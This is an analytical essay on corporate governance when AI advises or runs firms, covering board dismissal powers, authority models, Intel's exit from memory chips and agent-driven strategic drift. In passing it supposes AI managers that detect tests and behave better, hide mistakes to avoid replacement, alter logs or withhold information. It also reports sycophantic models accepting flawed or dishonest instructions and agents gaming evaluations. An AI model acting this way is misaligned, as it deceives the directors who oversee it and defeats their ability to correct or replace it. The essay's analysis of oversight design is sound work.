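Dismissal is probably the strongest power that boards have over managers, and public records are likely to understate how often they use it. Four of the eleven Israeli firms replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year studied. At least two of the four departures could have looked voluntary but were forced. One of these chief executives was good at launching and funding projects but poor at daily operations, and stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. Many months later, the directors agreed that they wanted someone else and made this clear. The chief executive found another job, and the company publicly thanked them for a significant contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite an earlier study, based on newspaper reports, that put forced departures at 16 per cent among large public companies, but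 cases like this one suggest that the true figure is higher.

Outside investors can also campaign for change. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 95 activist campaigns at Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026, down from 376 in the same months of 2024, though some of the pressure may have moved into private talks. Thirty-six of the 95 campaigns were contests over board seats. Activists sought some of the seats in 32 of these contests and control of the board in only four. Boardroom Alpha, which collects data on company boards, reported on four contests in early 2026, and activists won two of them, at WEX and Ingles. Winning seats does not necessarily change strategy. To show that activists steer companies, a study would have to follow what happened next, such as which businesses the new directors sold and whether the old board had already planned to sell them.

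### Which checks would work on an AI manager?

Boards and shareholders rarely overrule managers, yet most managers do not abuse this freedom badly enough to ruin the firm. Other pressures help to restrain them, and some of these would not work on an AI manager.

Boards can use pay to steer human managers because managers want money. Managers whose pay depends on the share price have a reason to raise it, and Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood argue that stock market pressure influences managers more than their legal duties do. A bonus would not motivate an AI system that has no use for money. A developer can reward good behaviour during training, but this usually happens before the firm gets the system and outside the firm's control. A board that replaced a manager with such a system would save the salary but lose an incentive it could adjust every year.

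Reputation would motivate an AI manager less than a human one, but it would give the board more information. Fama and Jensen think that outside directors do their job partly because a failure would damage their careers. An AI system has no career to protect, although its supplier could lose customers. Hundreds of firms can use the same model, so a board could examine a far longer record than any human candidate has. That record becomes less reliable whenever the supplier changes the model.

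Dismissal could work much better with AI than with human chief executives. Replacing a person can take months, and nobody knows how the successor will do. A board could give copies of several AI systems the same decisions the firm faced last year, compare their answers and switch to the best one overnight. This advantage would disappear if the firm could not operate without its current system, or if all the alternatives had the same faults. The comparison would also be of little use if a system could recognise a test and behave better during it. The threat of dismissal keeps many human managers careful, but it would have no effect on a system that was indifferent to replacement, and a system that wanted to stay in place would have a reason to hide its mistakes.

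An outsider can take over a firm even if its manager objects, by buying the shares or winning enough votes, and then replace the people in charge. Fama and Jensen describe this as a last resort for shareholders when the board has failed them. It should work equally well against an AI manager, and the buyer could install a different system at once. But takeovers mainly enforce profit, so they can work against human direction of the firm. If a grocery firm's directors keep serving housebound customers at a loss, a bidder can buy the firm, end the service and keep the money. A bidder could also replace a board whose insistence on choosing the strategy itself had reduced profits.

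Personal liability doesn't work on an AI system, because nobody can fine or imprison it. The company, its directors or the supplier would have to answer for what it did, perhaps without having known about it. For ordinary mistakes, losing the protection of personal liability may matter little, since shareholders have already been giving some of it up. Cooley counted 53 proposals in 2026 to limit the personal liability of officers at Delaware companies, and 87 per cent passed. The loss is greater for fraud, because fear of prison deters some executives and a company can't vote to exempt them from it.

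Human managers also share the needs of the people their decisions affect. They drink the local water and have elderly parents, and most would know without being told that a housebound customer should not go hungry. Gramitto Ricci and Greenwood observe that virtually nobody consistently chooses profit over every other value. Firms get this restraint without paying for it or writing it into a contract, and it covers many situations that short instructions leave out. An AI system has no such needs. It may have learned what people value, and an aligned system would act on that knowledge, but the firm would be relying on training for something it could largely take for granted in a person.

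Finally, a human chief executive depends on staff, who can refuse an order or report it to the board. Fama and Jensen also stress that colleagues learn things about each other that their superiors can't easily see, and that a good board hears from several top managers. An AI manager with an AI workforce would face these checks only if someone built them in. The firm could have AI systems monitor one another, but copies of the same model might all miss the same mistake. Records could be much better than with human staff, because AI systems could log every action and send the logs straight to the directors. The chief executive of the Israeli firm could not have withheld the operating figures if they had been sent that way. But the logs would help only if the AI manager could not alter them and someone independent read them.

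The precedent therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the optimistic view needs. Through a century of competition, owners of large companies have kept the profits and the right to dismiss managers, but they have chosen very little of the strategy. People could probably keep the same rights over firms that AI runs, as long as they can still tell when the AI is doing badly and have something to replace it with. The precedent is much weaker evidence that people could choose an AI's strategy, because owners have seldom chosen a human manager's. It also gives little evidence about whether people could hold a firm to any goal besides profit, since shareholders have rarely voted for one.

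## How does better information shift the choice of goals to the agent?

Boards can approve or reject proposals, a power Fama and Jensen call ratification, yet they almost never reject one. A likely reason is that managers know more about the business, so a refusal would often leave the firm worse off. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how real authority can pass to the agent as the agent's information improves, even though the principal keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide.

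### The model

A principal, such as a board, hires an agent to find a project for the firm. There are at least three candidates, and they all look alike until someone investigates. At least one would do serious damage, so a party that knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The model uses these symbols:

- B is the principal's profit from its favourite project, and b is the agent's private benefit from the agent's favourite. Private benefits include perks, better career prospects and less work.
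- α is the share of B that the principal can expect if the firm carries out the agent's favourite. β is the share of b that the agent can expect from the principal's favourite. Both are above 0 and no higher than 1, and they measure congruence, or how closely the two parties' interests match.
- E is the probability that the principal learns what every project would yield, and e is the probability that the agent does. Each party chooses its own probability by putting in effort. The costs of effort, g_P(E) and g_A(e), rise more and more steeply.

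An informed principal picks its own favourite, whatever the agent suggests. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because the agent's favourite is worth something to it and a guess could be disastrous. If neither party is informed, the firm does nothing. The expected payoffs are therefore:

principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

Each party adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it brings in. Writing g′ for the cost of that next bit, the two effort conditions are:

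(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

In the first condition, the principal compares the full profit B with the αeB it could expect if it left everything to the agent. The better informed the agent is, and the more closely its interests match the principal's, the less the principal gains by investigating. In the second, the agent benefits from its effort only when the principal is uninformed, so a principal that investigates a lot discourages the agent. The agent has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

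### A worked example

If the best project is worth B = 1, the agent's favourite gives the principal 0.9 of that, and the principal's effort costs E²/2, then the first condition becomes E = 1 − 0.9e. If the agent is an AI system, we can treat its effort e as fixed by its capability, since overruling software should not reduce it.

| Agent's chance of being informed (e) | Principal decides (E) | Agent decides | Firm does nothing | Principal's payoff after effort |
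|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 57.6% | 14.4% | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 14.5% | 81.2% | 4.3% | 0.87 |

An agent that is informed half the time decides 22.5 per cent of cases, and one that is informed 95 per cent of the time decides about 81 per cent. The principal can still overrule the agent at any time, but it investigates less because investigating rarely improves the result enough to be worth the effort.

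This also raises the principal's payoff from 0.60 to 0.87. In one version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project, and when they differ, the agent's favourite is worth nothing to the principal. In about 8 per cent of cases in that version, up from 2 per cent, the firm carries out a project that a fully informed principal would have rejected. The principal accepts these losses because it gets a good project far more often.

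Aghion and Tirole find that a principal can gain by going further and giving up its formal authority to a human agent, because human agents work harder to inform themselves when nobody can overrule them. That reason disappears if the agent's effort is fixed. In the example, giving up the right to overrule would lower the principal's payoff from 0.601 to 0.575 when e is 0.5, and from 0.866 to 0.856 when e is 0.95. Keeping the right is always at least as good, but it becomes worth very little as e rises. This supports Drexler's view that competition gives leaders little reason to surrender the final decision, at least where deciding causes no delay. It also means that we can infer very little about who is choosing from a board's right to decide.

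Adding agents has a similar effect to improving them. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal that divides its attention among several agents. With ten agents, each informed only half the time, the example gives E = 0.055, and the agents decide 47 per cent of cases instead of 22.5. Firms can copy AI agents cheaply, so a board could soon have far more than ten, and the proposals it approves without looking could add up to an emergent strategy. The principal also investigates only briefly before accepting a proposal when the decision is urgent, such as when a product will soon be obsolete.

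In the model, the agent chooses projects while the principal's payoffs stay fixed, so the model describes a loss of real authority over strategy and resource allocation more directly than over goals. It applies to goals when people need information to choose them. A grocery firm's directors, for example, can't sensibly choose between profit and growth without knowing what each would mean for prices, staff and debt. An AI that knows this better than they do will tend to propose the goal along with the plan. Better delivery data would give the AI less of an advantage in deciding whether the firm owes a service to housebound customers, because that question depends much less on forecasts.

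### When the principal stops gaining

If the principal chooses its effort well, its payoff in the example is (1 + α²e²)/2, so it gains from a better agent only if αe rises. Replacing an agent that is informed half the time with one that is informed 95 per cent of the time helps as long as α stays above about 0.47. Below that, the principal would have been better off with the less capable agent.

The principal must also notice the fall in α. Suppose the new agent's α is 0.5. A principal that knows this raises E to 0.525 and gets 0.61, slightly more than it had with the old agent. A principal that still believes α is 0.9 keeps E at 0.145 and gets 0.54, less than before. It also has fewer chances to discover the error, because it now investigates only about one case in seven.

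An uninformed principal can still make some use of its formal authority. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If one of the projects would cause a loss, the principal can refuse to approve any project until the agent rules that one out with hard information. A grocery board could refuse to close any depot until its AI showed, with records the directors could check, that no customer would lose deliveries altogether. This protects the board from harms it has thought of and can verify.

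An agent with its own interests might withhold information from the principal. In the model, it shares information that would make the principal's investigation easier only if β is greater than e. An agent that is almost certain to be informed would therefore keep quiet unless the two parties' interests nearly coincided. This would apply to an AI system only if it cared which project the firm chose.

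Delegating to a better-informed agent is efficient only when its preferences are close enough to the principal's, according to Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), as cited in *Behavioural feasible set*. A firm that delegates to AI because the AI is better informed must therefore also find out what the AI tends to favour.

### Chief executives with AI advisers

AI can also shift authority between people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025), the agent is a human chief executive who can consult an AI privately at almost no cost. The chief executive looks for a deal, tries to assess it and, if the assessment turns out to be wrong, can ask either the board or the AI for help. The board gives better advice, but asking the board reveals that the chief executive could not do the job alone, and an independent board may then find a replacement.

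For the chief executive to ask the board, this condition must hold:

board's chance of solving the problem × bonus + chance of keeping the job × value of the job ≥ AI's chance of solving it × bonus + value of the job

Without AI, the first term on the right is zero. A more capable AI increases the right-hand side, so asking the board for help becomes less attractive to the chief executive. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, one less likely to dismiss a chief executive who asks.

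Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with a board that solves 60 per cent of the problems brought to it. With their numbers, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance that the board is willing to dismiss a weak chief executive. This chance falls to 28 per cent if an AI can solve 20 per cent of the problems that defeat the chief executive, and to 23 per cent if the AI also makes the chief executive 50 per cent better at solving problems alone. The chief executive still asks the board in every case, so the AI weakens the board just by being available. Although the board becomes weaker in both cases, the firm's value falls when the AI substitutes for the board's advice and rises when the AI improves the chief executive's own work.

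AI strengthens the board only if it improves the board's advice by much more than it helps the chief executive. In the 20 per cent case, with the bonus unchanged, the chief executive would accept the original level of board independence only if the board's success rate rose from 60 to 92 per cent. If AI improves the board's advice and the chief executive's alternative by the same amount, the board still becomes weaker. If the AI gives better advice than the board, the chief executive stops asking the board for advice.

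*AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI could finally let boards exercise the informed, independent oversight the law expects of them. Ferreira and Li's result depends on chief executives needing their boards' advice, and their model assumes that directors could solve any problem if they had the time. But the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied rarely discussed strategy. Boards like these have less advice to lose, so a tool that helped them read the accounts might do more good than the model predicts.

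### Values built into the adviser

Firms that buy AI advice don't choose α directly. Developers train a model to favour some kinds of answer before any customer uses it. *Behavioural feasible set* uses its title term for the range of recommendations that a customer can still get from the model. Customers can move recommendations within this range through their instructions, but they can't widen it without access to the model itself.

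The paper measures distance from the model's usual answer with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model normally recommends an option with probability p, the distance to an even split is ½ ln[1/(4p(1 − p))]. The distance is 0.51 when p is 90 per cent and 1.61 when p is 99 per cent, so a strong default is much harder to reverse than a moderate one.

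The first experiment used 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the firm could either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Stopping production fitted the values that developers train into their models. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal in the table means that a model that had favoured the option fitting the developer's values chose the other in most of its answers under pressure.

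| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the developer's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The best evidence that training causes the rigidity comes from the two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, which differ in little besides their training. Neither commercial model, GPT or Claude, reversed on any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude in 11 per cent.

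A second experiment came closer to the choice of goals. The two Llama models ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as where to cut costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The overall imbalance among the five groups hardly changed, so training had mainly shifted priority from one group to another. A firm that switched between the two versions might change whose interests its plans served, even if no director had proposed the change.

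These were small models released by 2025, and the pressures were brief descriptions of the firm's situation. Nobody told the models that the board had already decided and wanted a plan. The results therefore show how hard it is to change what a model recommends, and a firm that ignores the recommendation may still get what it wants. Rigidity can also be useful, since a board facing bankruptcy may later be glad that its adviser kept recommending a halt to contaminated production.

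### Advisers that agree too easily

An adviser can also fail by accepting any goal it is given. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's stated view. They put one flawed instruction into each of three business scenarios. The first defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide as 100 users in the first month. The second told the firm to move half its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The third told the adviser to invent a cause for an incident so that a report would be ready on time.

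| Flawed instruction | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too small a goal | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible target | Noted the flaw but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invented report | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

The table covers only one scenario for each flaw, so it can't show how often these models flatter managers in general. But three of the four models accepted the bad goal, while only one accepted the dishonest instruction. This kind of flattery leaves the choice of goals with people but deprives them of the information that would have led them to choose differently. The firm may then pursue a poor goal very efficiently.

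Managers may not notice that the advice is weak. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also varied how ambiguous the tasks were. Clearing up every ambiguity raised the score for keeping to the task's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5, but did not significantly change how actionable the advice looked. Claude gave these scores, and 16 practising managers rated a sample of the answers as a check. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58, compared with Claude's 3.53, but the managers barely agreed with each other (the average correlation between two managers was 0.16).

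Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), whom Ferreira and Li cite, found a similar problem in experiments. When an AI answer was available, participants largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal knows that it is uninformed, but one that mistakes the agent's information for its own would see no reason to investigate or demand proof.

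*'I thought I was in control'* (Ganglani, 2026) reports an anecdote that fits this pattern. Xiankun Wu, founder of the AI company Kuse, said at a *Fortune* conference in Macau in December 2026 that he had believed he was in charge, then realised that "AI's cognitive influence has been everywhere". This is one founder's impression, and it doesn't establish that any decision would have gone differently without AI. The test described earlier, in which directors write down their own ranking of goals before seeing the AI's, would give Wu or anyone else in his position a better idea of whether AI is influencing their choices.

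### Would a second AI adviser help?

A board could get its own AI adviser to check the manager's proposals. In the worked example, if this adviser kept the board informed in 80 per cent of cases, an AI manager with e = 0.95 would decide 19 per cent of all cases instead of 81 per cent. The adviser would probably cost far less than a team of analysts.

In Ferreira and Li's model, giving the board its own source of information changes nothing, because shareholders have already set the bonus and the board's independence so that the chief executive tells the board everything. This result seems to contradict the point above, but it does not carry over to an AI manager that withholds information or makes mistakes it doesn't recognise, because the board could then learn something new from a second source.

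The board also has to understand the advice. If the second adviser only says that a plan is bad, the directors get soft information, which they can't check, and must decide which AI to trust. A board that always sides with its own adviser has moved real authority from one AI to another. If the adviser points to a contract or a sales record that the directors can check, they can choose for themselves.

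Overruling a better-informed manager can also make things worse. Ferreira and Li describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which the best division of authority depends on how many errors the last decision-maker corrects and how many it introduces, and AI is typically best placed to decide last. Aghion and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that an informed principal never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, the right to overrule could be a disadvantage if directors used it badly.

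The largest doubt is whether the two advisers would be independent. Suppose 10 per cent of the manager's proposals go against the board's wishes. An independent adviser that catches 80 per cent of these would leave 2 per cent of all proposals bad and undetected. If both systems have the same blind spot for half of the bad proposals, and the adviser catches 80 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to 6 per cent. A third adviser with that blind spot would only cut it to 5.2 per cent, whereas an independent one that catches 80 per cent of what remains would cut it to 1.2 per cent.

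The evidence on shared blind spots is indirect. In *Behavioural feasible set*, GPT and Claude, which come from competing companies, both chose the same option all 50 times in all 20 dilemmas when the wording was neutral. They may have been right, and agreement on good answers does no harm. The flattery study is more worrying, because three of the four models, each from a different company, accepted the same bad goal. A board that picked two of the four at random would have had an even chance of getting two that accepted it. A proper test would use questions with known answers and count how often two models were wrong together. If each were wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions.

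Boards can make their advisers more independent by buying from different developers and giving the second adviser direct access to the firm's records. Direct access matters because two different models will make the same mistake if the manager's AI has filtered the data for both. Boards can also tell the second adviser to argue against the proposal. *Behavioural feasible set* cites Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) for the idea that advocates present selective evidence, but that competition between opposing advocates limits this.

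Disagreement between advisers is useful even when the board can't tell which one is right. Under pressure, GPT reversed its recommendation in 15 of 60 cases and Claude in one, so they must have ended up disagreeing in at least 14. Many of these were choices between profit and someone else's interests, the kind directors should make themselves. A board could let the AI manager proceed where the advisers agreed and spend its limited time on the other cases. It could also review a random sample of the agreed cases to look for shared mistakes.

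## Can daily decisions add up to a strategy nobody chose?

A board can check every proposal it receives and still miss their combined effect. Suppose a factory makes two products, and every month its managers move 5 per cent of the first product's remaining capacity to the second, which earns more. After a year the first product has 54 per cent of its original capacity, and after three years it has 16 per cent, so the firm has almost left a market without anyone proposing it.

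An organisation's daily decisions can form a consistent pattern of action that nobody planned as a strategy. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, call this an emergent strategy and place it at one end of a continuum. At the other end is a purely deliberate strategy, in which leaders have a precise intention, everyone in the organisation shares it, and events turn out exactly as intended. Real strategies fall between the two.

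Two of the strategy types they describe resemble ways of using AI. In an "umbrella" strategy, leaders set boundaries and let others choose freely within them. In a "process" strategy, leaders control how the organisation makes decisions, for example by choosing the staff or the budget rules, and leave the content of the strategy to others. A board that gives AI agents a rule for spending money and lets them spend it has a process strategy, even if the directors don't think of it that way. Firms used such strategies long before AI, so there is a record of how they can turn out.

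### How budget rules shape strategy

In 1970 Joseph Bower, of Harvard Business School, published a study of how a large company decided on its investments. Managers close to a product noticed a need and defined a project. Division managers then chose which projects to back, knowing that a failure would hurt their own careers. By the time a proposal reached the top, these managers had made most of the choices. Top managers influenced the outcome mainly indirectly, through the targets and rewards they had designed, which made some projects worth proposing and others not. This may help explain why the Israeli and Korean boards described earlier refused so little.

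Bower and Clark Gilbert later said in an interview, quoted by the management site Adam Smith, Esq., that a firm's strategy is the sum of what its managers do, "which ideas they choose to bring forward", and which of those ideas get money. A summary of their work by the consultancy Innosight suggests that senior managers should pay less attention to the formal strategy and more to how the firm allocates resources, and that they should be able to bypass the usual process when necessary.

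Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, developed a related theory in which projects inside a firm compete for money and attention. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* turns the theory into a computer simulation and describes its two processes. In the induced process, managers propose projects that fit the official strategy. In the autonomous process, they propose projects outside it and look for spare resources to show that these can work. A firm that funds only projects that fit its strategy tends to reinforce that strategy, while one that funds whatever earns the most can move money to a new business without changing its official strategy.

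### Intel's exit from memory chips

Burgelman's best-known evidence, published in 1994, comes from the chipmaker Intel. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded the company in 1968 to make memory chips. In the 1970s it held over 80 per cent of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Intel also made microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, but these were a sideline. Commoncog's *Intel’s Near Death Moment*, which draws on the memoir of Andy Grove, then one of Intel's top managers, reports that memory developers had a new building in Oregon while the microprocessor designers worked in a corner of a factory.

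The two products shared factories. According to Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), production managers met every month to divide capacity among products, using forecasts of sales and gross margin (revenue minus the cost of production). Burgelman describes the rule as maximising the margin on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts many chips. For example, if the margin was $1,500 on a wafer of microprocessors and $1,000 on a wafer of memory chips, the rule favoured microprocessors. If the price of memory then fell and its margin dropped to $400, the rule favoured microprocessors even more, though nobody had changed it.

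In the early 1980s, Japanese firms began selling better memory chips at lower prices. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) reports that by 1986 about 75 per cent of the chips from Japanese production lines worked, compared with 60 per cent for similar American chips. Meanwhile, IBM had chosen an Intel microprocessor for its 1981 personal computer, which sold far better than IBM expected. In 1983 and early 1984, Intel could not meet demand for any of its products. The rule for dividing capacity, which matters most in a shortage, favoured microprocessors.

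By 1984 Intel had only 2 to 3 per cent of the DRAM market. According to Lécuyer, Burgelman concluded that middle managers had in effect chosen to leave that market in 1983 and 1984 by giving manufacturing capacity to microprocessors. But Intel's official strategy was still to make memories. In Burgelman's (2005) teaching case, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*, top managers at the end of 1984 still have to decide whether to leave.

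Intel's managers argued for roughly a year about what to do with the company's memory-chip business. Some wanted to build a huge memory factory, while others hoped for a technical breakthrough or a profitable niche. In the middle of 1985, Grove asked Moore, then the chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore said that he would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves.

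Even then, the exit took months. Grove put a new manager in charge of the memory business with orders to close it, but the manager persuaded him to finish developing products they both knew Intel had no plans to sell. When the sales staff finally told customers about the exit, most had already found other suppliers, and some said it had taken Intel a long time. The developers in Oregon had also seen the exit coming before senior management did. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, but by 1992 it was the world's largest semiconductor manufacturer.

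The margin rule accounts for only part of the fall in market share. Intel already had about a dozen competitors by the end of the 1970s, and its factories were inefficient, so rivals would have taken much of the market under any rule. The rule does explain why Intel's factories moved towards microprocessors while its leaders were still committed to memories.

### Did Intel's people keep the goal?

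The case supports the view that people can keep the goals and delegate the rest. People wrote the rule, and it served their goal of making a profit better than their own strategy did. It also took very little effort to maintain, because one rule settled a long series of allocation decisions. The rule extended a policy that Intel's founders had chosen. Lécuyer describes how Intel in the 1970s sold each new chip at a high price while it was the only producer, then dropped the chip once rivals had copied it and cut the price. Through the monthly meetings, Intel did much the same with memories.

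But the case also supports the opposite view. Moore and Grove had formal authority throughout, but the people at the monthly meetings had much of the real authority over which business Intel was in. The two men approved a strategy that the factories had been following for more than a year, and by then Intel had little memory business left to keep. They still made important choices, such as moving the Oregon developers to microprocessors and making Intel the sole supplier of its next microprocessor, the 386, and these helped determine how well Intel did after the exit.

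If Intel existed to make a profit, the rule changed only its strategy, but if it existed to make memory chips, the rule changed its goal too. Over dinner with a group of local managers, one of them aggressively asked Grove whether he could imagine Intel without memory chips. Grove said he could and, in his words, "all hell broke loose". For managers like these, making memory chips was part of the company's purpose.

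A rule that allocates resources by profit margin protects only what the margin measures. If a grocery firm assigns its delivery vans by profit per hour, it will gradually stop serving housebound customers on distant routes, even if its directors would have voted to keep serving them.

How a firm measures profit also affects the outcome. Rumelt points out that Grove judged the memory business by its full costs, including a share of the company's overheads. In most years, memory revenue covered the direct costs of making the chips, so a different accounting method would have made the case for leaving look weaker. A rule that works once can also fail later. Rumelt describes how Intel's strict profit requirements later discouraged it from entering markets with lower margins, and how its chief executive turned down Apple's request to make the iPhone's processor. Burgelman acknowledged that Intel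 might just have been lucky in the 1980s.

### AI agents with budgets

The closest parallel to Intel's monthly meetings is a firm that lets an AI agent divide its computing power among projects. Suppose the agent gives each hour of computing to whichever project has the highest expected return. An established product has sales figures to base an estimate on, but a new research project has none, so it gets few hours, produces few results and gets even fewer hours the following month. The simulation paper describes the same problem in human firms, where a new business often can't show that it is worth funding until it has had funding. After a year, the firm may have stopped long-term research even though nobody cancelled it.

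Prices can have a similar effect. A pricing agent in the grocery firm might raise delivery fees in a district where few people order. Some customers leave, each remaining delivery costs more, and the agent raises the fees again. Each increase may make sense given that week's data, but together they end delivery to the district.

AI purchasing agents can make a firm dependent on one supplier. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that PactumAI automates many smaller supplier negotiations for firms such as Walmart. The paper reports no drift toward dependence there, but it could happen. If an agent accepts the lowest bid in each of a thousand negotiations, and one supplier is usually slightly cheaper, the others may close or find other customers. The firm then has a single supplier that no manager selected, and that supplier can raise its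 prices.

Coding agents make lasting choices too. An agent that needs a database will probably use the one its last program used, because the two programs will work together easily. After several hundred programs, the firm may be tied to one cloud provider and unable to offer a product that customers can run on their own machines. The directors don't know they gave up that product, because they never discussed it.

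Trumpler and colleagues describe how such agents take on more of the work as their autonomy increases. At the lowest level, an agent only carries out tasks that people design. At higher levels it creates the tasks, then breaks a goal into smaller goals, and finally interprets the goal itself. The framework assumes that people own the goal at every level, but Intel's example shows how little that can guarantee. An agent told to "improve delivery" has to decide whether that means faster delivery or wider coverage, and many decisions based on one interpretation can settle which of the two the firm pursues.

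The pressure to allow this much autonomy may be weaker than it seems. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated supply chain, where each stage orders beer from the one above it, and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and costs. Higher autonomy helped the stages closer to the brewery and harmed those closer to the customer. A firm that measured results at only one stage could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole chain.

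### What would make the drift harder or easier to see?

Intel shifted its capacity at monthly meetings, over years. If an AI agent made the same 5 per cent shift in remaining capacity every day, the first product would be down to 1 per cent of its original capacity within 90 days, roughly the time between two quarterly board meetings. A company can't convert factories that fast, but it can reallocate computing power and advertising or change its prices.

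Speed also removes a safeguard. Burgelman thought Intel might have done worse if it had left the memory-chip business earlier, because the slow exit helped keep the company from changing too fast. A firm that drifts into a new market within a quarter has no time to find out whether it has the skills to compete there.

Many small decisions can hide a pattern, especially if several agents make them. A pricing agent that raises fees in a district and a fleet agent that sends fewer vans there may both stay within their limits, and a manager who checks each agent separately will find nothing wrong. AI may also replace the people who would have noticed the pattern. Intel's developers and customers knew what was happening before its leaders did, but a firm where agents run the factory and negotiate with customers' agents may have nobody in that position.

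The complete logs that AI agents can keep would help, especially if another AI system summarised where the decisions were leading overall. Directors need to know, for example, that at the current rate the company will stop serving the northern district by March, and they can't learn that from a report that it made 40,000 price changes, all within the limits.

But Intel's leaders had good information and still acted late. Grove later admitted that many of the threats were clear in the early 1980s, and wondered whether he had spent so much time writing a management book in those years to avoid facing them. He observed that people with no emotional stake in a decision see sooner what needs to be done. An AI adviser could supply some of that detachment if directors regularly asked it what a new chief executive would change. It could not do so if it told them what they wanted to hear, as some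 of the models in the flattery study did.

Simulation can show what a rule will do before a firm adopts it. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology* models a firm resembling Intel and varies its starting resources, its funding for experiments and its allocation rule to see how each affects the way the firm adapts. The directors of a grocery firm could likewise simulate their van-allocation rule under three years of rising fuel prices and see which districts would lose their vans. If they object to the result, they can change the rule before any customer loses a delivery. Simulation covers only the conditions that somebody thinks to test, and Intel in 1975 might not have tested a Japanese price war.

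### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent writing on AI in companies contains far more warnings about this kind of drift than evidence of it. Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *The quiet erosion of agency in the age of AI* (2026) that companies lose the ability to direct themselves "one decision at a time", as leaders stop questioning what AI recommends. Kazim helps run a company that sells AI oversight, and his article gives no example of a business this has happened to.

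*Move 37 in the Boardroom* (Liberty, 2026) mentions a more concrete case, an experiment by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School. A lead AI wrote an 87,500-word compliance manual in twelve days while trying to stop the agents under it from gaming their evaluations. This looks like an emergent pattern, because many attempts to fix a problem produced a bureaucracy. But it happened in an experiment, and a person could read the whole manual in about six hours or delete it instantly.

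Neither article documents a company whose AI agents moved it into or out of a market before its leaders had decided to, the way Intel's middle managers did. Such a case could exist without outsiders knowing, since firms rarely publish how they allocate resources. Burgelman could reconstruct Intel's exit because he had close access to the company. To make a convincing case about AI, a researcher would need similar access, including dated logs of the agents' decisions and minutes showing what the directors believed at the time.

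### The reversal-cost test

Most drift is harmless because people can undo it. If a firm has drifted into relying on one supplier, for example, its directors can sign a contract with a second. For judging whether people still set the direction, accumulated decisions count as a strategy only when reversing them would take more resources than the people in charge have. This is stricter than Mintzberg and Waters' definition, which covers any consistent pattern, including one that a manager could easily reverse.

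The cost of reversal includes rebuilding what the firm gave up, paying penalties on contracts and losing profit during the change. How much the people in charge can pay depends on their cash and credit and on the firm's slack, which is how far it can depart from maximising profit and still survive. Fierce competition reduces slack, so the same drift becomes irreversible sooner in a firm with thin margins.

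Intel's retreat from memory chips would have become irreversible later than its market share suggests. Burgelman noted that its factories could at first switch between memories and microprocessors fairly easily, so reversing the early shifts would have cost little. By 1985, staying in the memory market meant building a modern plant. Some of Intel's engineers proposed one for about $100 million, or 7 to 10 per cent of a year's sales for what the company called the "$1.0–1.5 billion company we were becoming". Intel could probably have raised the money. Rumelt thinks the plant would have earned little but kept Intel at the forefront of efficient manufacturing. Competing on price with Japanese firms for years would have cost more than the plant, though the amount was less certain. Moore and Grove could therefore probably still have chosen to stay in 1985, but at a much higher cost than two years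 earlier.

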